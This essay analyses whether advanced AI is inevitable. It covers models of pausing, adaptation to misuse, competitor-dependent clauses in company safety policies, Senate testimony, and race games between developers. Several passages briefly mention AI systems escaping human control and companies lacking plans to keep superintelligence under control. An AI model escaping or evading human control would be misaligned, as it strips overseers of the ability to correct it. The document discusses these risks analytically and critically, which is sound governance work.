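A pause could also make later progress more dangerous. If companies keep installing chips while they aren't allowed to train stronger models, they will have a lot of unused compute when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute. After a one-year pause, a developer would have four times as much compute and would advance twice as fast from the same starting point. Bostrom lists such a jump among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

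In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start of the period lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. This is because the developer later moves quickly through the stages where each month is most dangerous, which avoids more risk than the waiting adds. But a pause that starts after about the thirteenth month raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If people make many more mistakes when progress is very fast, even an early pause could do harm.

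A government could prevent the jump by controlling how the pause ends. Suppose a developer would have needed half its compute for research before a one-year pause, and has four times as much compute afterward. It could then follow its original schedule using one-eighth of its compute for research, and the government could require it to use the rest for safety work or serving customers. This wouldn't help if a treaty collapsed suddenly and everyone started racing again.

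Growing compute also makes an agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one of them six months ahead. If both stop and the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up if it restarts at the beginning of the agreement, but less than six if it restarts after two years of chip growth. The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. That rises to 25.5 months if both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth starting.

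These figures rest on invented payoffs, so they are not a reason to plan around the nineteenth month. The useful result is that better inspection methods can allow a longer delay. Limits on new chips, as in MIRI's draft treaty, should also help, since the delay ends only because compute keeps growing.

The timing of any delay also matters. Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely, often for a few months to a few years. Researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. This makes sense if companies would stop at that point, but the pressure to continue may be greatest when a company has AGI and its rivals are only months behind. A month of pause is probably more useful late in development, but governments that want one will need inspectors and legal powers in place beforehand.

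### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Preparation becomes more important as q rises. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and repairing the damage.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make an attack less likely by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders. If the group attacks anyway, the electricity company may be able to stop it with software that finds and fixes weaknesses. If the power still goes out, hospitals with backup generators can keep their patients alive, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner.

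A generator works whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. This kind of adaptation doesn't require anyone to control the technology, and it lets people keep its benefits. If a company removes knowledge of viruses from a model to stop terrorists, it also makes the model less useful to students and doctors, whereas better defences against disease leave the model as useful as it was.

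Adaptation can be slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Some damage may also be hard to undo. If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, the resulting political unrest could make it harder to pass laws to help them.

### How long defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks how society could use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what a new capability will let criminals or terrorists do, and ends when the capability is widely available.

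She rejects attempts to indefinitely prevent such capabilities from spreading. She compares them to controlling uranium in a world where the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on a given AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective.

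For biological weapons, she suggests using the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve outbreak detection and develop treatments that work against many viruses. She wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. Governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying the public release of the most capable models, or by testing models early enough to anticipate a danger.

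The buffers may be shorter than her plan needs, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones on hacking tests by only four to seven months. If a hospital network needs 18 months to replace its old software and has a six-month buffer, it will be a third of the way through when attackers get the capability. Another six months would let it finish two-thirds. Modest delays can therefore make preparation much more useful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that a long moratorium would give society time to deal with lost jobs and new weapons.

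Toner accepts that buffers might not be enough if AI advances very fast and several dangers arrive together. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Safety methods that careless developers would use

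If somebody is going to build a dangerous system anyway, it matters a great deal whether the least careful developers use good safety methods. They are more likely to use these methods if they are cheap.

Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of building AGI first, with a 10% risk of disaster if it does. A careless rival has the other 30%, with a 40% risk. The overall risk is 19%. If only the careful developer will pay for an expensive method that halves its risk, the total falls to 15.5%. If both developers adopt a cheap method that cuts their risk by only a quarter, the total falls to about 14%.

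In Grace's more extreme case, two developers have equal chances of reaching AGI first, and one of them is doing no safety work. If the other puts all its effort into safety, it will certainly lose the race, but its rival will get half the benefit of its safety work. In her model this is still better than racing, because a half-safe AGI built by the rival is less dangerous than an unsafe AGI built by either developer.

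Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread this way. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. The method later made language models better at following instructions and less likely to produce abuse. Nearly every major developer adopted it, including those with little interest in safety, because customers liked the results. But it also helped turn language models into successful products, which attracted more investment and probably sped up the race. A safety method that makes AI more profitable may therefore spread quickly but leave less time to deal with the remaining dangers.

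### Building the safer technology first

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, people may be able to build protection against it first. Speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago uses this idea to answer Barnett and colleagues' claim that the order of invention is fixed. He argues that nobody needs to invent bigger arrows before building bigger shields.

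His main example is renewable energy. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised them because they could see the harm fossil fuels were doing. Manufacturers became more efficient as they made more panels. Panel prices have fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. In many places solar power is now the cheapest source of new electricity.

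Renewables provide about a third of the world's electricity, which is less than Drago's figure of close to half. His example still holds, because governments made a technology competitive much sooner than the market would have. It also shows that this can take a long time, since solar power needed about forty years of support and the world still burned more coal in 2024 than ever before.

Drago wants investors to do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. Companies selling such tools would have many customers and so could improve them quickly. He thinks they need to start now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend. He has an interest in this because his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI for individual users. His plan seems most likely to work for products that can compete within a few years. If replacing workers turns out to be much cheaper, subsidies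 for tools might only delay the replacement, unless governments also protected some jobs by law.

Defensive software may be an easier case. A program that finds weaknesses can help attackers or defenders, but a defender who finds a weakness first can close it permanently.

### Money and results so far

Some evidence suggests that defensive AI can work. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The seven teams' systems found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted, along with 18 that were already in the software. We can't infer from these results how many attacks such systems will prevent, because many hospitals and water companies are slow to install repairs that already exist.

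Public funding has been inconsistent. In May 2025 the US health department announced a $500 million programme to develop vaccines that protect against many strains of flu and other viruses. Three months later it began closing 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost as much, even though mRNA is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus. CISA, the US agency that helps protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

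Private donors may fill part of the gap. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on making society more resilient to AI. The foundation didn't say in its announcement how much would go to each.

Climate policy offers a rough comparison, because governments pay for adaptation, such as flood defences and hardier crops, while still trying to cut emissions. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of the climate finance rich countries provide or raise for poorer ones goes to adaptation, and most of the rest goes to reducing emissions.

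None of these figures measures how much harm a given amount of preparation removes. The 2% used for r at the start could easily be ten times too high or too low. Governments could improve the estimate by measuring things such as how quickly hospitals fix known flaws, or how often a laboratory can order dangerous DNA without anyone checking.

### Choices that make sense either way

Some actions are worth taking whether or not a harmful development can be stopped.

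| Action | If people can still stop the development | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of advanced chips | Inspectors can check a treaty | Governments can predict who will get a capability and when |
| Protect model weights from theft | Nobody can get around a pause by stealing a model | Defenders have longer before attackers get it |
| Make safety methods cheaper | Countries have less to lose by agreeing to safety rules | Careless developers are more likely to use them |
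| Repair software and prepare for outbreaks | People are safer from today's hackers and diseases | Attacks using stronger AI do less damage |

Other actions are gambles on q. A company that speeds up its own AGI project because it believes AGI is coming anyway may do great harm if it is wrong. A campaign that spends everything on a worldwide ban will leave people unprotected if the ban fails.

When a government can't tell whether a development is avoidable, it should be especially reluctant to lose options it can't get back. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the development is unavoidable, and expects to find out in two years. With s at 5% and r at 2%, its best choice today is preparation, which removes 2% of the expected harm. If it can wait for the answer without losing either opportunity, it will try prevention in the 30% of cases where that could work and prepare in the rest.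 On average it removes:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2% = 2.9%

That is almost 50% more. But the government can wait only if prevention will still be possible in two years. Once companies have sold millions of chips without keeping records, inspectors may never find them all. A chip register is therefore worth starting now, even for a government that expects to spend most of its money on preparation.

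## How AI companies and governments argue from inevitability

Some frontier developers exist because their founders believed that AGI was coming anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen regardless, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public nine years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2019 Altman told the *New York Times* that technology happens because it is possible. According to Obsolete, he was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs.

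Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has called its strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also argues that researchers need access to the most capable models because some dangers may appear only in them. This argument also depends on inevitability, because nobody would need to study those dangers if nobody built the models.

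### What the argument needs

The argument "It will be built anyway, so it is better that we build it" has four premises: somebody else would build the technology if we didn't, they would build it at about the same time, they would be less careful, and our joining in would not speed up everyone else.

Suppose that existing companies would build AGI with a risk R of disaster. A new company has a chance w of getting there first, and its AGI would carry a smaller risk, a. But its entry speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time for safety work and adds d to the risk, whoever wins. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if:

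w(R − a) > d

If R is 40%, a is 20% and w is 20%, joining lowers the risk by 4 percentage points before we subtract d. If each lost year of safety work adds two points, the company does more harm than good if its entry brings AGI forward by more than two years. If the company is no safer than its rivals, bringing AGI forward at all increases the risk.

Altman was probably right in 2015 that somebody else would try to build AGI. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and DeepMind's founders openly wanted to build it. Several companies are now determined to go ahead, so if any one of them withdrew, it would hardly change the chance that somebody tries.

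Anthropic once ran something close to a test of how long one company can delay a technology by holding back. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by eight months at most. Google had also held back, keeping a chatbot it demonstrated in 2021 mostly to itself.

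But the third company was OpenAI, whose founders had made the same argument when they started it. Musk left OpenAI and in 2023 founded xAI, again saying he could build safer AI than the existing companies. Three of the five American frontier developers were therefore founded by people who thought somebody worse would otherwise build AGI first. Each new company makes it more accurate for the next founder to say that AGI will arrive without him.

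A company's opinion of its rivals is poor evidence that they are less careful, because if five companies each claim to be the most responsible, at least four are wrong. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter about Meta's plans for superintelligence. According to Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, he contrasted Meta's plans with those of unnamed rivals, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

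The developers' safety efforts do differ, though. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded them that same month. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, and Meta and xAI a D each, but no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep superintelligent AI under control. Anthropic can reasonably say that it is more careful than xAI, but this barely supports its argument if both would probably lose control of a superintelligent system.

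The premise that joining in doesn't speed up everyone else has the worst record. Google announced a competitor to ChatGPT within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". DeepSeek later learned from OpenAI's first reasoning model that the approach worked. Anthropic cut the causes of its recent speed-up from METR's report so that competitors couldn't copy them, which suggests it expects its advances to help others when they become known.

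Nobody knows how much earlier AGI will arrive because of OpenAI. If the company brought it forward by only a few months, its founders could still have been right to join the race. But if ChatGPT started an investment boom that would otherwise have come five years later, joining would have been justified only by a much larger advantage in safety than any company has shown.

### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

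Anthropic also built an assumption about its rivals into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules that describe what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In the original 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

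Even then there were exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how they grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. The second version allowed it if another developer would soon reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

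Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
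|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic promise? | Not to train or deploy dangerous models unless it can keep the risk acceptable | To follow its own plan and recommend stricter measures to the industry |
| What if it can't make the risk acceptable? | It implied that it would pause | It may continue, but has to explain why in a public report |
| How do its rivals affect its safeguards? | It starts from strict standards and may lower them if a rival is careless | It starts from looser standards and adds to them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
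| What if AI doubles the speed of AI progress? | It needs security that can stop governments from stealing its models, at minimum | It recommends similar security to the industry and promises research towards it |

The last row became important in November 2026, when Anthropic said that AI had done what the row describes at the company. Under version 2.2, the company would have had to protect against theft by governments, unless it used its exception for cases where rivals are careless. Under version 3.0, its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical development work, test its models more thoroughly and publish the results. Its actual security may be better than its promises require.

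Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can double the speed of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a lead will be rare while OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are about equally capable. The second situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce the risk at least as much as its competitors' do.

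Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it paused some of its training that summer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

In an April 2025 update to its safety rules, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, tell the public about the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that this line was one of the main targets of the update's critics.

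Google gives itself more freedom than OpenAI does. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets Google consider other public models when it decides whether one of its own is safe enough to release. If similar models are already available with few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework also lets Google accept weaker security than it recommends if others use the same level for similar models. The passage doesn't include any of OpenAI's conditions.

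Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem", in which one company's efforts achieve much less if the others don't do the same. This is true when several companies have a capability, because a thief can steal the least protected model. But when only one company has the capability, its security protects everybody, whatever its rivals do.

### When every company has such a clause

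Suppose two companies each have a model that could help terrorists make a weapon. If only one company releases its model without safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If both do, the chance is 11%, since most terrorists need only one model. Each company can truthfully report that, given the other's release, its own adds only one percentage point. Together, the two reports account for 2 of the 11 points and leave out the other 9. If one company adds safeguards, the risk falls to 10%, but if both do, it falls to zero.

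Anthropic compares the risk from its own models with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It can't remove those risks alone, but some of them come from companies that can make the same comparison with Anthropic's models.

One careless company is also enough to give all the others an excuse, while Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only when every competitor with a similar model is careful. If each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that they all are is only 33%.

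OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how far its safeguards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. The two more careful companies could both drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third.

Anthropic replies that refusing to adjust would be worse. It writes in version 3.0 that if it stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. They were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped the pause, but they had already doubted that it would keep that promise. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would have been so damaging. They conclude that it is better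 to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise that the company would break.

This is a better defense of the company's honesty than of its decision to act when it did. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to. One-sided commitments have also influenced rivals before. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and Williams and Freund count eleven others that followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on these policies. Williams and Freund worry that companies will now copy the weaker version without the public reports that Anthropic added to make up for it. They also argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for binding rules.

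A company's promise about its rivals can also make a race less intense. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, but such a promise would give careful companies less reason to hurry.

### What senators heard

Claims of inevitability also affect what governments consider. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She sorted statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three recurring assumptions: AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies were building it in line with American values. The technology industry was the largest group at the hearings, though its exact share is unclear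 because Leach reports 21 witnesses in one place and ten industry participants out of sixteen in another.

Her model is an older dispute that the political theorist Langdon Winner described. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on the harvester, many people dismissed the plaintiffs as enemies of progress without considering their complaint.

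At one Senate hearing, William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone could obtain the algorithms. This is a good argument about AI that already exists, but it doesn't show that nobody could stop the next generation of models, for which developers would need huge numbers of chips like those Nvidia sells. Altman told senators that OpenAI could either release its technology gradually, giving society time to adjust, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach notes that Altman took the technology's existence as given and left open only how to release it.

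Some senators had similar assumptions. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. His forecast was correct, but he was one of the few people in the country who could have tried to make a pause happen, and a legislator's expectation that nobody will act is a poor reason for not acting.

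Leach's study is good evidence that senators repeated the industry's assumptions and brushed aside a pause, but weaker evidence that these assumptions are why Congress did so little. She goes too far in concluding that belief in inevitability kept senators from considering laws that would slow development or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing, Altman himself proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework with a similar licensing body, which could have slowed a company by refusing it a licence. Congress never passed the framework. Leach also gives representative quotations, not counts, so we can't tell how often witnesses or senators disagreed with the dominant view.

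In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds similar language in texts agreed at the United Nations, the OECD and other international organisations. He finds that these texts present the age of AI as inevitable, which leaves governments to choose between managing its effects and doing nothing. Some of his evidence is thin. For example, he cites the OECD's 2019 statement that AI was transforming societies and would probably do so increasingly, which is an ordinary forecast and has been right so far.

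### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026, several people who run AI companies called for restraint in the pace of AI development. Such calls included an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted that "Dario is right".

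Letting the evaluators in is the only one of these steps that Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators may find dangers that persuade a company to stop, but their presence alone doesn't slow progress. The steps that would directly slow it depend on rivals and foreign governments, as do Anthropic's strictest safeguards in version 3.0 of its policy.

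President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying in remarks quoted by Business Today that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". This applies the companies' argument to countries and depends on the same premises, that China is trying to build the same thing on a similar schedule and that American speed does not affect Chinese efforts. These premises are doubtful given the current evidence about China's plans.

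On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, criticised the belief in inevitability directly. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wrote the post after an Anthropic mathematician said that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. (His proof remained unverified, according to Common Dreams.)

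Wang also wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", which sounds like a contradiction. He may mean that superintelligence will very probably come, but people can still decide whether to hand society over to it. The next day, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg had asked every company to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of developing AI that improves itself.

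Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang didn't say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make companies do so. Fithian's own proposal is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an agreement with China. For Wang's claim to affect what anyone does, he would need to say which path he prefers and what Meta will do if its rivals refuse to take it.

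Some legislators have gone much further than Blumenthal did in 2023. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new government department to oversee AI. After Wang's post, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to adopt these policies, and Representative Yassamin Ansari also demanded a ban. They may not succeed, but members of Congress are now openly debating an option that Blumenthal dismissed in a sentence when he chaired the 2023 hearings.

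### Does the claim serve the companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". People assume that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. AI Now says this belief attracts investment in data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already use. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued that the harm data centres do to the climate is worth accepting because people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change and AI has a better chance of solving it.

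AI Now also cites the Reagan administration, which spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on a programme to advance AI, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed to meet its own goals. Fear of a rival can evidently persuade a government to pay for AI research that doesn't work, but this one case doesn't show whether today's companies are exaggerating.

AI companies clearly benefit from the claim of inevitability. It is harder to show that they make the claim for that reason, and it might be true even if they do.

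One sign of self-interest would be companies dropping the inevitability claim when it becomes inconvenient. Leach noticed that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict regulation would stifle it. An innocent explanation is that AI will advance somewhere in the world but the United States could lose its lead. A clearer sign would be a company telling legislators that no law could stop AGI while telling its investors that a law might delay its own AGI project by years and that nobody else was close. Researchers could look for this in stock market filings, where companies must describe risks to their business.

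Altman's email shows he made the argument privately before OpenAI existed, although he was also hoping to interest a very rich man in his project. His 2017 story about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is stronger evidence for the critics, because he told it while asking for government money.

Companies may repeat the claim that advanced AI is inevitable because it suits them, but they didn't invent it. Some people believed it long before they could make money from it. Vinge, for example, was a mathematics professor and novelist when he argued that competition would make superintelligence unstoppable.

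AI Now also argues that warnings of human extinction help the industry by making its products seem powerful. But if predictions of success and disaster both count as advertising, almost any claim about powerful AI would seem to count too. AI Now also relies on a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. Rapid progress since then has weakened that argument, but companies could still be exploiting a belief in inevitability even if AGI is close.

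It is hard to infer companies' motives from their 2026 statements. A company that asks to slow down seems to be acting against its own interest, since it earns money by releasing better models. But an agreed slowdown could also protect the leaders from newer competitors, and Zuckerberg's proposal would probably hurt Meta less than Anthropic, because AI has already sped up Anthropic's research so much. We would learn more about a company's motives if it supported a binding limit on its own training while it was ahead, and kept to that limit when it began to lose customers.

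## How belief in inevitability changes behaviour

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable can change what people do, even when it is made sincerely. Some people may give up trying to prevent advanced AI, while others may stop worrying about it or hurry to build it before a rival does. Philosophers were already arguing more than two thousand years ago about whether believing an outcome is inevitable is a reason to give up.

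### Is there any point in calling a doctor?

In *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), Cicero describes what the Greeks called the idle argument. If you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't save you. You are fated to do one or the other, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this reasoning would do nothing all their life. He adds that the same argument can be made without fate, by supposing it has always been true that you will recover.

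The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought that fate governs everything, but he rejected the idle argument, which holds that fate makes action pointless. Some outcomes, he said, depend on particular actions. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and the wrestler Milo can't compete at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover.

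O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, describes someone bitten by a venomous snake who is going to recover because he will go to hospital for the antivenom. Even so, he would die if he stayed at home. O'Keefe makes the same point about thinking. Weighing up a job offer can lead to a better decision than tossing a coin, even if earlier causes have settled what the decision will be.

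The mistake in the idle argument is going from "you will recover" to "you will recover whatever you do". People make the same mistake when they treat a confident forecast of AGI as proof that nobody can prevent AGI.

Chrysippus accepted that some fated events are simple, such as Socrates dying on a certain day whatever he does. AGI's arrival may be almost like this for one engineer whom a company can replace, but not for all developers together, because AGI won't exist unless somebody builds it.

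The ancient critic Carneades still objected that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that a later version of the idle argument is a real problem for the Stoics. But these are objections to causal determinism, which has no bearing on whether AGI is near-inevitable.

### From "it will happen" to "we should hurry"

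Barnett and colleagues treat inevitability as a reason to act rather than to sit idle. They say full automation is coming regardless, and invite software engineers to join their company and help "accelerate the inevitable". This is consistent, because they think people can affect when it arrives. But inevitability is no reason to want something sooner, as the example of death shows.

Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they argue separately that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend people's lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their reasoning is roughly:

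1. Full automation will happen sooner or later.
2. We can make it happen sooner.
3. It would be better if it happened sooner.
4. So we should make it happen sooner.

The first premise, that full automation is inevitable, adds very little, because the conclusion follows from the second and third alone. There would be an even stronger reason to work on full automation if it were good but might never happen, and a reason to delay it for as long as possible if it were bad and inevitable. Inevitability means that full automation will happen eventually, but it doesn't determine whether 2035 would be a better date than 2060.

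So the case for acceleration depends on the third premise. Barnett and colleagues say the benefits will probably far outweigh the downsides, but they don't estimate either. They would also need to show that automation in 2035 would go about as well as automation in 2060, when there would have been 25 more years of safety research and new laws. Someone could agree with them about inevitability and still want to slow down.

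### A game between two developers

Believing that nobody can stop AGI can also help make it true. Suppose two developers each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choices.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

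Let p be the probability that the other developer holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Holding back is therefore better when:

4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3

If each developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing is worth 2.7. Both hold back, and each gets 4. Suppose they then read articles saying that AGI is unstoppable, and each lowers its estimate to 60%. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and each gets 2. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the articles were right.

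The result changes if the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from holding back for every value of p, so a developer will race even if it is certain that its rival won't. Convincing both developers that AGI is avoidable wouldn't stop them, because they aren't racing out of fear of each other. A government would have to change the payoffs instead. With a fine of 1.5 points for racing, holding back would be better whenever p was above 50%.

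Grace uses a similar game in which the technology might destroy both sides. A side loses 1 point by building AI, and if either side builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10 points. If there is no disaster, a side that built AI alone takes 10 points from the other. On average, a side scores −1 if it builds alone and 0 if neither side builds. A side whose rival builds scores −6 on average if it builds too and −10 if it holds back. Each side therefore does best by copying the other.

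We can replace her 50% with any chance of disaster, d. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20d, and building alongside a rival is worth −1 − 10d. Comparing these values with 0 and −10 respectively gives three ranges of d.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best move | Does it matter what you expect the other side to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | No |
| Between 45% and 90% | Do what the other side does | Yes |
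| Above 90% | Hold back | No |

Grace made up the payoffs, so these boundaries aren't estimates of the real risk at which companies would stop. But the game does show that beliefs about a rival matter most when the danger is large but not overwhelming. It also shows that developers who race because they think AI is fairly safe won't stop just because their rivals promise to, unless they first change their minds about the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier race model, somebody always builds the AI, so beliefs can affect only how carefully it is built.

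Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is inevitable. They reason from the pressure to be first and offer no measurements. OpenAI's founding fits their account, since one reason Altman gave for starting it was that somebody was certain to build AGI. But a company might also race because it thinks AGI is possible and would be extremely profitable, as in the second version of the game. To tell these motives apart, historians would need cases in which a developer changed its plans because it changed its mind about its rivals.

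If Fisher and Severini are right, AGI is also not near-inevitable for those competitors as a group. They could avoid it if each came to expect, with good reason, that the others would hold back.

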